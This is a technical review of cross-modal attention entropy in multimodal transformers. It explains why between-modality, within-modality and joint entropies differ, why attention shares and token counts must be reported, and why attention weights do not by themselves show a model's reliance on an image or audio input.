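# Cross-modal attention entropy as a signal of reliance on one input modality in multimodal transformers

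## Attention, entropy and reliance: the background

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text, images and audio. Its attention mechanism gives each small piece of the input a set of weights over the other pieces, and these weights govern how information moves between them. Attention entropy measures how spread out the weights are. It is cross-modal when the weights run from one modality to another, or over several modalities at once. Some researchers use cross-modal attention entropy as a clue to which input a model depends on.

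Researchers need a signal of reliance because a model can accept an image and still answer from the text alone. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys many cases of this, which it calls modality collapse, and concludes that text often dominates in models that handle both text and images.

### From text, images and sound to tokens

A transformer works on tokens, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that each represent a small piece of the input. For text, a tokenizer splits the string into words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned vector for each one.

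Images have no words to use as tokens, so Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, divided each image into square patches. They flattened the pixels of each patch into a list and multiplied it by a learned matrix to get a token vector of the required length. An image of H by W pixels, with patches P pixels wide, yields HW/P² tokens, so a 512 by 512 image with 16-pixel patches becomes 1,024 tokens.

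Newer models differ in how they represent images. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss model in which a separate image tokenizer replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with one code from a codebook of 131,072 entries. The language model treats these codes as extra words in its vocabulary. Other models, such as LLaVA, run the image through a pretrained vision encoder and project the resulting vectors into the same space as the text vectors.

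Sound goes through similar steps. The model in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) first turns a recording into a mel-spectrogram, a table of the energy in 128 frequency bands with a new row every 10 milliseconds, and an encoder converts that table into vectors. The number of tokens depends heavily on the design. Apertus 1.5 uses 40 tokens for each second of audio, or 2,400 a minute, while the encoder in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) produces 6.25 a second, or 375 a minute. A typed question about the same recording might take ten or fifteen. Text is usually a small minority of the tokens in a multimodal model's input, which matters when interpreting reports of how much attention each modality receives.

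### Queries, keys, values and the softmax

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model relied on attention to relate the words of a sentence to one another, and the attention mechanism has changed little since.

Learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. When the model updates a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may read. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way.) The model then divides each product by the square root of d, the number of entries in the key, to keep the numbers in a workable range. The resulting scores can be positive or negative.

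A function called the softmax then converts the scores into weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These are the attention weights. Finally the model multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them all up. In matrix form, with Q, K and V holding the queries, keys and values of all the tokens:

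Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Attention multiplies each value vector by its weight and sums the results, so a large weight on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing.

A transformer runs this computation in several attention heads side by side, each with its own matrices. It joins their outputs and projects them back into a single vector per token. It then adds this vector to the one the token already had (a residual connection) and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. These steps make up one layer, and the next layer starts from its output. Vaswani and colleagues used 8 heads per layer and stacks of 6 layers. The "Large" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 16 heads in each of 24 layers, so every token in it has 384 separate sets of attention weights. Any single figure for a model's attention therefore depends on which heads and layers were chosen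 or averaged over.

### Two ways to let modalities meet

Self-attention takes its queries, keys and values from the same set of tokens, while cross-attention takes its queries from one set and its keys and values from another. Multimodal models use both, and what an attention entropy can mean depends a good deal on which type it measures.

In the first design, the text keeps its own sequence, and separate cross-attention modules add information from the image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) traces this pattern from the early vision-language models ViLBERT and LXMERT to Flamingo, which added such modules to a language model whose weights stayed mostly fixed. The second design, joint self-attention, puts text and image tokens in one sequence and runs ordinary self-attention over all of them. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) call this token insertion and describe it as the dominant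 way to build vision-language models, although cross-attention still requires fewer computing resources for long video.

Böhle and colleagues write out token insertion and cross-attention side by side. For a text token that comes after an image of N tokens, token insertion uses one softmax over the text before the image, the N image tokens and the text since the image. Cross-attention uses a softmax over only the N image tokens, and the model adds the result to the output of a separate self-attention layer that covers only text.

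The sum-to-1 rule therefore has different effects in the two designs. In joint self-attention, image and text share the total, so more weight on the image means less on the text. In a pure cross-attention module, every text token gives the image a total weight of exactly 1, whether the image is useful, irrelevant or blank. These weights can only describe how attention is distributed within the image. How much the model draws on the image rather than the text must be reflected in the size of the output that the module adds.

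Most language models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The model sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them zero weight. If the image comes before the question, the question tokens can attend to the image tokens, but not the other way around. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) describes a model for video with sound that cuts the two streams into short chunks and places each chunk's visual tokens before its audio tokens. Under a causal mask, the audio tokens in a chunk can attend to that chunk's visual tokens, but the visual tokens can't attend to that chunk's audio. Older models with a single encoder for text and image, such as VisualBERT, have no such restriction.

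Joint self-attention also changes the image tokens. At every layer they attend to the tokens before them, so by the middle of the model, a token in an image position may carry information from preceding text. The cross-attention models that Böhle and colleagues study leave the image vectors as the encoder produced them.

### Shannon entropy

Since attention weights are non-negative and sum to 1, they have the form of a probability distribution, and one can apply to them the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. This is Shannon entropy. For weights p₁ to pₙ it is

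H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits. A weight of zero contributes zero.

If a token attends to four others and weights them equally, each has p = 1/4 and contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits. If all the weight falls on one token, the entropy is 0. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 give an entropy of 1.75 bits. The maximum entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens, which is 10 bits for the 1,024 tokens of the image above. Many researchers divide by this maximum to get a normalised entropy between 0 and 1.

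Attention entropy does not depend on which tokens receive the weight. A model that puts 90% of its attention on text and 10% on the image has an entropy of 0.47 bits between the two, and so does a model with the proportions reversed. A low value can show at most that attention is concentrated. Identifying the favored modality requires the attention shares, which are the total weights on each modality.

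Researchers also compute entropy over different things. Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026), in *C3PO*, compute it over text, audio and image as three competing blocks. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, compute it over the individual tokens of the modality that the model is reading. These two quantities share a name, but one can rise while the other falls.

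### What reliance means

From here on, reliance on a modality means how much a model's output changes when the information in that modality is removed, replaced or blocked. This is close to what Sim and colleagues call modality contribution, the extent to which a modality influences the model's predictions. Suppose a model receives a photograph of a banana and the question "What colour is the banana?" If someone blacks out the photograph and the model still answers "yellow" with the same confidence, it did not rely on the photograph for that question.

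A model's accuracy doesn't show how much it relies on the image. Most bananas are yellow, and a model that has learned this from text can score well on questions about their color without the picture. Sim and colleagues give an example of a model that picks the "correct" option when the image is entirely black. A model can also depend heavily on an image, misread it, and get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly without the image.

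Attention to a modality is distinct from reliance on it. Sim and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues (2020), who found that a special summary token in a vision-language model attends more to text than to the image. They also cite Zhu and colleagues (2022), who studied models that follow written directions through a visual scene and found that masking the text tokens caused a sharp drop in performance, while masking all the visual tokens did not. The survey lists both findings as model behaviour that contributes to modality collapse, but the first describes only attention weights, while the second shows how performance changes when input is masked.

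Attention shares sum to 1, so one modality can gain only if another loses. Reliance on each modality need not add up to a fixed total, which is a reason to expect attention and reliance to differ. To name the colour of a car in a photograph, a model needs both the question and the picture, and removing either one can change the answer completely. If a caption also names the colour, removing only the caption or only the picture may change nothing.

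*SIGMA* (2026), a study of models that estimate the severity of depression from clinical interviews, measures reliance and attention entropy separately. To measure reliance, the researchers swapped each of 56 test participants' data in one modality for another participant's and counted how many predicted scores changed. They also divided the entropy of each attention module by the entropy of perfectly even weights. In the trained models, this ratio was 1.000 for every cross-attention module, which means that each one averaged evenly over all the utterances of the other modality. The ratio is the same whether or not that average carries information the prediction needs, so only the swap can show whether the model relies on it.

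### A weak and a strong hypothesis

The idea that attention entropy reveals reliance comes in two strengths.

The weak version is that entropy correlates with reliance on one modality. Across many inputs or many models, the output would tend to depend mainly on one modality when attention is concentrated, meaning entropy is low. This claim is statistical, so it can be true despite many exceptions, and it may hold for one model family or kind of task and fail for another.

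The strong version holds that entropy can be read as a measure of reliance. A given entropy value would then indicate the same degree of reliance wherever it appeared, and a change in entropy would indicate a change in reliance. A single well-controlled case in which entropy changes but reliance does not is enough to refute this as a general rule. For comparison, pulse and temperature often rise together, so a fast pulse gives a doctor reason to check for fever, but it does not measure temperature.

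Few researchers defend the strong version outright, but the way they describe attention tends to suggest it. In a textbook chapter (*Transformers and visual Transformers*, 2023), Courant, Edberg and colleagues explain that the attention matrix measures "how important a token" in one input is with respect to a token in another, and readers can easily take importance to mean influence on the answer. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the models they probed concentrate 87–95% of their attention on text, and they describe those models as committing to one modality while ignoring contradictory evidence. That description is a claim about reliance, which the attention share alone does not establish. Zhu and Wu are more careful. They describe which models attend narrowly and which diffusely, then say that intervention experiments are needed to test whether such patterns matter to how the model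 functions.

Attention entropy is still an appealing signal because it is easy to compute. A model computes its attention weights every time it runs, so calculating their entropy requires one forward pass (a single run of the input through the network) and no labels. Testing reliance directly takes at least one further run for each modality, and some methods take many more, with different tokens masked each time. It also requires choosing what to put in place of the missing image or sound. If entropy were even a decent proxy for reliance, one could monitor a deployed model on each input for signs that it had stopped using its camera or microphone, with little extra computation. Vaswani and colleagues suggested, as a "side benefit", that self-attention might make models more interpretable.

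Measuring attention entropy is fairly easy, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial interfaces do not give. Swapping an image works through any interface that accepts one. The full table of attention weights also grows with the square of the number of tokens. A sequence of 3,500 tokens, roughly one image and a minute of audio in Apertus 1.5, produces about 12 million entries for every head in every layer. Fast implementations of attention avoid storing that table. Mukherjee and colleagues had to leave video out of their entropy analysis because of memory limits.

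## Three entropies that share one name

Entropy computed from attention weights can measure how attention divides between modalities, how it spreads across the tokens of one modality, or how it spreads across all tokens. Researchers have published all three measures, often under the same name, and a single equation connects them.

### The formulas and the chain rule

Take one reading token, and write aⱼ for the attention weight it gives to token j. The attention share of modality m is the sum of the weights on that modality's tokens:

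sₘ = Σ aⱼ, over the tokens j of modality m

*Escape the Language Prior* (2026), a study of models that reason about recordings, tracks this sum for sound and calls it "audio attention mass".

**Between-modality entropy** is the entropy of the shares:

H(between) = −Σ sₘ log₂ sₘ, over the modalities m

With two modalities, the entropy of the attention split between them ranges from 0 bits, when one receives all the attention, to 1 bit, when each receives half. With three, the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

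**Within-modality entropy** describes the spread inside one modality. The weights on that modality's tokens sum to sₘ rather than to 1, so one first divides each of them by sₘ to get rescaled weights qⱼ = aⱼ / sₘ. Then

H(m) = −Σ qⱼ log₂ qⱼ, over the tokens j of modality m

Within-modality entropy is calculated separately for each modality, after dividing its attention weights by their sum. This division removes the effect of the modality's share of total attention, so attention spread evenly over an image has the same within-image entropy whether the image receives 90% of the total or 0.1%.

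**Joint entropy** ignores the grouping and uses the original weights:

H(joint) = −Σ aⱼ log₂ aⱼ, over all tokens j

To connect them, note that every attention weight is a share multiplied by a rescaled weight, aⱼ = sₘ qⱼ. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the joint entropy becomes

H(joint) = −Σₘ Σⱼ sₘ qⱼ (log₂ sₘ + log₂ qⱼ)

Inside each modality the qⱼ sum to 1. The terms with log₂ sₘ therefore reduce to −Σ sₘ log₂ sₘ, which is the between-modality entropy. In the terms with log₂ qⱼ, the share sₘ is a common factor, and what remains is sₘ H(m). This gives the chain rule:

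H(joint) = H(between) + Σ sₘ H(m)

We can treat a reading token's attention as a random draw in two stages, first of a modality and then of a token within that modality. The uncertainty about the final token is the uncertainty about the modality plus the average uncertainty that remains once the modality is known, called the conditional entropy. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* introduced entropy for messages in 1948, but the rule holds for any distribution whose outcomes fall into groups.

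Tokens can also be grouped by something other than modality. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) groups image tokens by object and measures uncertainty at that level. By the same algebra, the within-image entropy splits into the entropy between objects and the share-weighted entropy within them.

### A worked example

Suppose the input has 24 text tokens and 576 image tokens. A reading token spreads 0.8 of its attention evenly over 4 of the text tokens and the other 0.2 evenly over all the image tokens. Each of those 4 text tokens receives a weight of 0.2, and each image token receives about 0.00035.

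The between-modality entropy is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits. Even attention over 4 tokens has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and over 576 tokens log₂ 576 = 9.17 bits. The chain rule then gives a joint entropy of

0.722 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9.17 = 4.16 bits

Now swap the shares, so that the text receives 0.2 and the image 0.8, and keep the pattern inside each modality as it was. The joint entropy becomes

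0.722 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9.17 = 8.46 bits

| Entropy in bits | Text 0.8, image 0.2 | Text 0.2, image 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Between modalities | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Within the text | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Within the image | 9.17 | 9.17 |
| Joint | 4.16 | 8.46 |

The preference has reversed completely, but three of the four numbers are unchanged. The joint entropy has doubled because the wide spread of attention over the image now counts for four times as much in the weighted sum, even though attention is no more diffuse within either modality.

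### Why the attention share has to stand beside the entropy

The between-modality entropy stayed at 0.72 bits because its formula sums one term per modality, and the order of the terms does not change the sum. As with the earlier 90-to-10 split, the value shows that one modality dominates the attention but not which one.

A third modality makes the entropy still more ambiguous. It is exactly 1 bit when two modalities split the attention equally and the third gets none, but it is almost the same, 1.01 bits, when one modality gets 0.77 of the attention and the others get 0.115 each. Some modality is guaranteed more than half of the attention only when the entropy is below 1 bit. Mukherjee and colleagues report average shares of 0.151 for audio and 0.115 for images in Gemma-3n, a small open model. If the remaining 0.734 is text, the entropy of these shares is 1.10 bits, and it would be the same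 if the audio and text shares were swapped.

The joint entropy doesn't reliably identify the dominant modality on its own, even though it changed when the shares traded places in the worked example. It depends on the spread inside each modality as well as on the shares, so different combinations can produce nearly the same value. If the image receives 0.8 of the attention over just 14 of its tokens, and the text receives 0.2 over 4 of its own, the joint entropy is 4.17 bits, almost exactly the same as in the original case, where the text had the 0.8.

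Within-modality entropy similarly ignores position. Two image patches that split the attention equally give 1 bit whether they are neighbours or in opposite corners. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second measure. It counts the separate connected regions formed by the patches that make up the top 30% of the attention, then subtracts one so that a single focus scores zero.

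For the balance between modalities, a simpler remedy is to report the attention shares, because readers can compute the between-modality entropy from the shares but can't recover the shares from the entropy without further information. Token counts are useful too. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026) reports both for an experiment in which Qwen3-Omni-30B received the same passages as a recording, a picture of a page and plain text. At layer 2, the recording received 10.2% of the attention across 1,170 tokens, the page 4.4% across 1,080 tokens, and the text 25.9% across 318 tokens. These numbers show how much attention the passages received in each form and how thinly it was spread, neither of which an entropy would have shown.

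The shares need to come from the same set of attention weights. *Escape the Language Prior* takes the largest audio share in any attention head of a layer and averages those maxima over several deep layers. This is a reasonable way to track attention to audio through a long answer, since the paper finds that particular heads specialise in audio. But maxima computed this way for audio, text and images would generally come from different heads and could add up to more than 1, in which case they would not form a distribution and the entropy formula would not apply.

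### Normalised forms

The three entropies have very different maxima. In the worked example, the between-modality entropy can't exceed 1 bit, the within-text entropy can't exceed log₂ 24 = 4.58 bits, and the joint entropy can't exceed log₂ 600 = 9.23 bits. Dividing each by its own maximum puts them all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- normalised between-modality entropy = H(between) / log₂ (number of modalities)
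- normalised within-modality entropy = H(m) / log₂ (number of tokens in m)
- normalised joint entropy = H(joint) / log₂ (number of all tokens)

The between-modality entropy stays at 0.72 because its maximum was already 1. The within-text entropy becomes 0.44 and the within-image entropy 1.00. The joint entropy becomes 0.45 when the text has the larger share and 0.92 when the image does.

Normalised entropies don't obey the chain rule. Substituting them gives 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 1.27, which exceeds the maximum of 1, because normalising divides each entropy by a different number. Combining them requires converting them back to bits first.

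A value of 1 also means something different in each case. If a token attends equally to all 600 tokens, the joint entropy and both within-modality entropies are at their maximum of 1. But the between-modality entropy is only 0.24, because the image has 96% of the tokens and so receives 96% of the attention.

Normalising an entropy, by dividing it by its maximum, also makes its unit irrelevant. Base-2 logarithms give entropies in bits and natural logarithms give them in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats, but this factor cancels when the maximum is computed with the same logarithm. An unnormalised entropy has to be reported with the base of its logarithm. *Layer Roles Matter* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines an unnormalised entropy without stating the base, then combines it, by a harmonic mean, with another quantity that never exceeds 1. Changing from bits to nats would alter the entropy's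 weight in that mean and could change which layers of the model score highest.

Other divisors can distort comparisons between inputs of different lengths. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) examines models that receive several example images and captions before the image they have to describe. It calculates attention entropy by adding up the entropies of all N reading tokens and dividing by N². Dividing by N would give the average entropy per reading token, but the second N is unrelated to the maximum. If every token attended evenly to all the others and itself, the formula would give (log₂ N) / N, or 0.015 for 600 tokens and 0.009 for 1,200. The value would fall by almost half even though attention was just as even in the longer input. The paper's charts also rescale the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This preserves the shape of a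 curve from layer to layer, which is mainly what the paper discusses, but absolute levels can no longer be compared.

### Direction: who reads whom

The entropy of attention from text tokens to image tokens is a separate quantity from the entropy of attention from image tokens to text tokens. The two are computed from different rows of the attention table, so they can differ. A word in the question may spread its attention over the whole picture while each patch of the picture attends to a single word. Zhu and Wu compute both directions, and in the five models they compare, the typical normalised entropy differs between directions by 0.28 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The term "cross-modal entropy" is therefore ambiguous unless the direction is stated.

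The two directions also describe different parts of the computation. Text tokens that attend to the image can carry visual information towards the answer, while image tokens that attend to the text change how the model represents the image in later layers. Attention from the tokens that generate the answer is more direct evidence of what the answer depends on, though information may have crossed between modalities earlier. Some models explicitly use both directions. *Multi-Modal Sensing and Fusion in mmWave Beamforming for Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that aims a vehicle's radio beam using a camera and a point cloud, which is a set of measured positions in space. In one attention module the image attends to the point cloud, in another the point cloud attends to the image, and the model joins their outputs.

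Papers use arrows and prepositions in opposite ways to show the direction of attention. Zhu and Wu draw the arrow from the modality that supplies the queries to the one that supplies the keys, so their T→V is text reading the image. The beamforming paper follows the flow of information instead, so attention "from" the image "to" the point cloud has queries from the point cloud and keys from the image. *Hypergraph and Latent ODE Learning for Multimodal Root Cause Localization in Microservices* (2026), which presents a method for finding faults in large software systems, also follows the flow of information. Both conventions are sensible, but "text to image" has opposite meanings under them. Stating which modality supplies the queries avoids the problem.

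A model's design can also fix the entropy in one direction. In SAIL, one of Zhu and Wu's six models, the entropy is exactly zero for image tokens reading text. They attribute this to SAIL's hybrid attention design, so they leave the value out of their main comparison. Their formula adds a very small constant to the attention share before rescaling the weights, to avoid dividing by zero. If image tokens can't attend to text at all, every rescaled weight is zero, and so is the entropy. The entropy is also practically zero when all the attention falls on one word. The attention share distinguishes the two cases because it is zero only in the first.

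### Which published metric is which

Huang et al. and Mukherjee et al. both measure between-modality entropy, but they count attention from different tokens. Huang et al. study models that judge emotions from video, sound and text, and they call their measure Modality Entropy. For each layer, they add up the attention that every token gives to each modality, including the token's own, and compute the entropy of the resulting shares. They use this entropy to decide how to adjust each layer.

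Pooling all the reading tokens gives most of the influence to the modality with the most tokens. In the earlier example of 24 text tokens and 576 image tokens, if the image tokens come first, a causal mask lets them attend only to one another. If every text token gives 0.8 of its attention to text, the pooled text share is 24 × 0.8 / 600, or about 0.03. The Modality Entropy is then 0.20 bits and the dominant modality is the image, even though every token that can attend to both modalities gives text four times as much attention as the image.

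A high Modality Entropy doesn't require any cross-modal attention. If three modalities have equal numbers of tokens and each token attends only to tokens of its own modality, each modality receives a third of the total attention and the entropy is at its maximum. Because even shares may come without much interaction, Huang and colleagues add a measure called Cross-modal Intensity, the fraction of all attention that runs from a token of one modality to a token of another. It would be zero in this example.

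Huang and colleagues write that a low Modality Entropy "reflects strong reliance on a dominant modality", but the formula contains only attention weights. *Separating Module Gain From Transport Plan Contribution* (2026), a study of facial expression recognition from video and sound, argues that, in general, learned cross-modal weights do not establish that predictions depend on the correspondences they encode.

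Mukherjee and colleagues calculate each modality's share of attention from the tokens the model generates, which makes the measure more relevant to the answer. In the C3PO benchmark, they average the attention weights over heads, add them up for text, audio and image, and average the three shares over the generated tokens. They then compute the entropy of those shares, average it over the middle layers, and compare the result with correct answers. The maximum is 1.58 bits, and the averages they list for correctly answered questions range from 0.64 to 1.00. The text share includes the fixed tokens of the chat template as well as the words of the question, so a large text share does not necessarily mean attention to what the user wrote.

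Zhu and Wu's normalised cross-modal entropy and the spatial entropy of Mann and colleagues are both within-modality entropies. Zhu and Wu take the attention weights that tokens of one modality give to tokens of the other, rescale them to sum to 1 and divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of tokens attended to. The rescaling discards the share of attention that goes to the other modality, so they report that share separately as the "routing ratio". Mann and colleagues use the attention that answer tokens give to image patches to test whether focused attention goes with correct answers. They also rescale the weights but don't divide the entropy by its maximum, which depends on the number of patches. In one of their models, Qwen2-VL, this maximum varies between images because the model accepts images at varying resolution.

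The two measures also average at different points. Suppose two answer tokens each attend to a single patch, but not the same one. Zhu and Wu's method takes the entropy for each reading token and averages the results, which gives 0. Mann and colleagues average the attention maps first, which puts half the weight on each patch and gives an entropy of 1 bit. Averaging before taking the entropy never gives a lower value than averaging afterwards, and it gives a higher one whenever the separate maps differ. The same applies to heads. If one head attends only to text and another only to the image, each has a between-modality entropy of 0, but averaging their attention first gives 1 bit.

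| Metric | Which entropy | Tokens that read | What they read | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised cross-modal entropy (Zhu and Wu) | Within-modality | All tokens of one modality | Tokens of the other modality | Yes |
| Modality Entropy (Huang and colleagues) | Between-modality | All tokens | Video, audio and text, as shares | No |
| Mid-layer attention entropy (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Between-modality | Generated tokens | Text, audio and image, as shares | No |
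| Spatial entropy (Mann and colleagues) | Within-modality | Answer tokens | Image patches | No |
| Attention entropy (*What do vision-language models see in the context?*) | Joint | All tokens | All tokens | Divided by N² |

Low entropy can indicate reliance on one modality only when the entropy is measured between modalities. Low spatial entropy means that the attention on the image is concentrated on a few patches. This might happen when a model uses the image to find an object, but it could equally happen when the model gives the image only a thousandth of its attention. Results about within-modality entropy therefore can't confirm or refute a claim about the balance between modalities unless each modality's share of total attention is also reported.

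In pure cross-attention modules, one modality always receives all the attention, so any entropy is within-modality. *SIGMA*'s ratio to even weights is a normalised version of this entropy. *Mitigating Audiovisual Mismatch in Visual-Guide Audio Captioning* (2025) also computes a within-modality entropy, for audio attending to video frames, and feeds it into a learned gate that controls how much visual information enters the caption. The entropy affects that model's output only because the designers built in this connection.

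Several other measures have names that suggest cross-modal balance but measure something else. The "image–text entropy" in *ENCORE* (2026) is an entropy over image tokens alone, given the prompt, so it describes how scattered the relevant parts of the image are, not how the model divides its attention between image and text. *AgilePruner* (2026) defines "attention entropy" for a summary token inside the vision encoder, which attends to image patches before any text is involved. The entropy in *Don't Blink* (2026) is computed from output probabilities rather than attention weights. It measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the 20 most likely next tokens, so it rises with uncertainty about the next token, regardless of where the model attends.

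## What changes the entropy when reliance stays the same

Between-modality entropy is the entropy measure most directly related to reliance, but it can change even when the model depends on the image as much as before. It also depends on how many tokens each input has, on a few tokens that attract attention in almost any context, and on how researchers average the attention weights. The effect of these factors on the entropy is usually easy to calculate. Showing that reliance stayed the same is harder, and only some of the experiments below do so.

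### Token count

In the earlier example of 24 text tokens and 576 image tokens, equal attention to every token puts 96% of the total on the image and gives a between-modality entropy of 0.24 bits. This looks like heavy dependence on the image, even though no token gets more weight than another. Shrinking the image to 24 tokens while keeping the weights equal raises the entropy to 1 bit, which looks like perfect balance.

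*Allocation Before Ranking* (2026), which presents a method for discarding redundant audio and video tokens, includes a formula that isolates the effect of token count. It splits each token's key into the average key of its modality, c, and a remainder, ε. For a query q, the ratio of the two attention shares is then

ln (s_audio / s_video) = q·(c_audio − c_video) + [ln Σ exp(q·εᵢ) − ln Σ exp(q·εⱼ)]

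where the first sum runs over the audio tokens and the second over the video tokens. If all the remainders are zero, every exponential is 1, each sum equals the number of tokens, and the bracket becomes ln (n_audio / n_video). Token count therefore enters as a logarithm. For 576 image tokens against 24 text tokens it contributes ln 24, or 3.18. Every text token would need a score 3.18 higher than every image token, and so 24 times the weight, for the two shares to be equal.

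The same logarithm appears in *CAR* (2026), a study of how to drop image tokens to save computation. Over layers 13 to 19 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without a correction, the remaining tokens received 0.60 of the attention that the whole image had received in object localization, and 0.74 in visual question answering. When k of N tokens remain, adding ln(N/k) to each of their scores multiplies each exponential by N/k, which makes up for the missing tokens. In question answering, this correction restored the most attention of the three settings compared but gave the lowest accuracy.

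Input format influences attention as well as token count. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* reports that video had more tokens than audio but drew only a quarter as much attention at layer 2. When Qwen3-Omni-30B received the same passages as text and as recordings, the text drew 9.2 times as much attention per token. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) tests format more directly by replacing chosen image tokens with the text tokens closest to them in meaning. Attention to those positions rose substantially in every group of layers. The paper argues that the meaning stayed the same, so the model must have responded to the change of modality. But the nearest word may be a rough substitute for an image patch, so some content may have changed too.

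Token counts also change while a model writes its answer. After 200 generated tokens, the input of 24 text and 576 image tokens has grown to 224 text and 576 image tokens. Under even attention, the image share drops from 96% to 72% and the entropy rises from 0.24 to 0.86 bits. A chart of entropy over the course of the answer would seem to show the model moving from the image to a balance of both, even though it attended equally to every token throughout.

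Cross-attention to a modality with only one token has zero entropy, regardless of the token's content. *CRAFT*, by Gulati, Srinivas and colleagues, describes a system at Amazon that predicts delivery failures and other problems with orders. It represents an order's structured data with more than 300 tokens, but its text history with just one. If the order-data tokens attend to the text, the softmax has only one key and always gives it a weight of 1, whether the text is decisive or useless. The designers therefore made the text token attend to the order data instead, so that the softmax has many keys to weight.

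### Two indices that allow for token count

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, define two measures that take token counts into account. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and they have since revised it. Let A_T be the total attention that the generated tokens give to text and A_O the total they give to the other modality, with n_T and n_O tokens respectively. The Modality Dominance Index compares the average attention per token:

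MDI = (A_T / n_T) / (A_O / n_O)

The Attention Efficiency Index divides the text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens:

AEI = [A_T / (A_T + A_O)] / [n_T / (n_T + n_O)]

MDI and AEI both equal 1 when attention is spread evenly across all tokens, whatever the token counts. If 24 text tokens receive 0.8 of the attention and 576 image tokens receive 0.2, each text token gets on average 96 times as much attention as each image token, so MDI is 96. Text makes up 0.04 of the tokens, so AEI is 0.8 / 0.04 = 20, and text gets 20 times the attention it would get under an even spread.

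Wu and colleagues computed both indices for ten model-benchmark pairs covering images, video, audio, time series and graphs (networks of linked items). They averaged over all heads and reported the first two, middle two and last two layers separately. In the last two layers, text tokens received more attention on average than non-text tokens in every setting except graphs. They call this text dominance, but they are measuring attention per token, which differs from both text's share of attention and the model's reliance on text.

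Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows how far these can differ. The table lists the model's image shares on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that filters out questions answerable from text alone, and adds the between-modality entropy calculated from them.

| Layers | Image's attention share | Between-modality entropy (bits) | MDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 95.1% | 0.28 | 2.26 |
| Middle two | 65.2% | 0.93 | 21.12 |
| Last two | 54.4% | 0.99 | 33.10 |

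In the last two layers, attention is split almost evenly between the image (54.4%) and the text (45.6%), so the entropy is almost at its maximum. But MDI is 33, which indicates strong text dominance per token, because the image's share is spread over far more tokens. The contrast is greater in VideoLLaMA3-7B, where video receives 50.9% of late-layer attention. The entropy is almost exactly 1 bit, but MDI is 157.53.

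### Repeating the same tokens

To test whether redundant tokens cause text dominance, Wu and colleagues kept the text prompt fixed and repeated the other modality's tokens 5 and 10 times. The repetitions lengthened the input without adding new content. MDI in the last two layers rose each time:

| Model and input | Original | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, speech | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 |
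| ChatTS-14B, time series | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 |
| GraphGPT-7B, graphs | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 |

AEI also rose, from 1.08 to 5.09 for speech, from 1.37 to 5.13 for time series and from 0.90 to 1.14 for graphs. The graph model began with more attention per graph token than per text token and ended with less attention per graph token than per text token.

Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to attention dilution, in which more tokens share the attention and each gets less. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding tokens to a softmax also reduces the weight of each text token. The ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so if every copy had scored as high as the original, every token's weight would have shrunk by the same factor. MDI would have stayed the same, and the audio's total share would have risen. The increase in MDI therefore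 means that the repeated tokens scored lower, relative to the text, than the originals had. This could be because the copies come later in the sequence or because each can attend to the ones before it.

The shares changed much less than MDI did. Calculated from the averages, the ratio of audio to text attention increased by only about a third when the audio was repeated 10 times, whereas equal scores would have increased it tenfold. The total attention to audio seems fairly stable, so each audio token receives less of it when there are more tokens.

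This experiment measured attention but did not test how the answers changed when the repeated input was removed. Ten copies of a recording plausibly matter about as much to the answer as one, but this is an assumption. Wu and colleagues list possible confounds in the replication as a limitation. They also suggest that task wording contributes to text dominance, since audio and time-series prompts contain essential instructions, but they describe this evidence as correlational.

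### Does a high MDI mean the model ignores the image?

Wu and colleagues also compared MDI with a direct test of reliance. They sorted MMMU-Pro questions into five equal-sized buckets by their MDI in LLaVA-1.5-7B, then measured accuracy with the image and with all image tokens removed. In the lowest bucket (MDI 0.7 to 1.8), accuracy was 15% with the image and 20% without it. In the highest (6.0 to 15.6), it was 30% with the image and 10% without. Removing the image lowered accuracy most where the text received the most attention per token, the opposite of what one would expect if MDI measured reliance on text.

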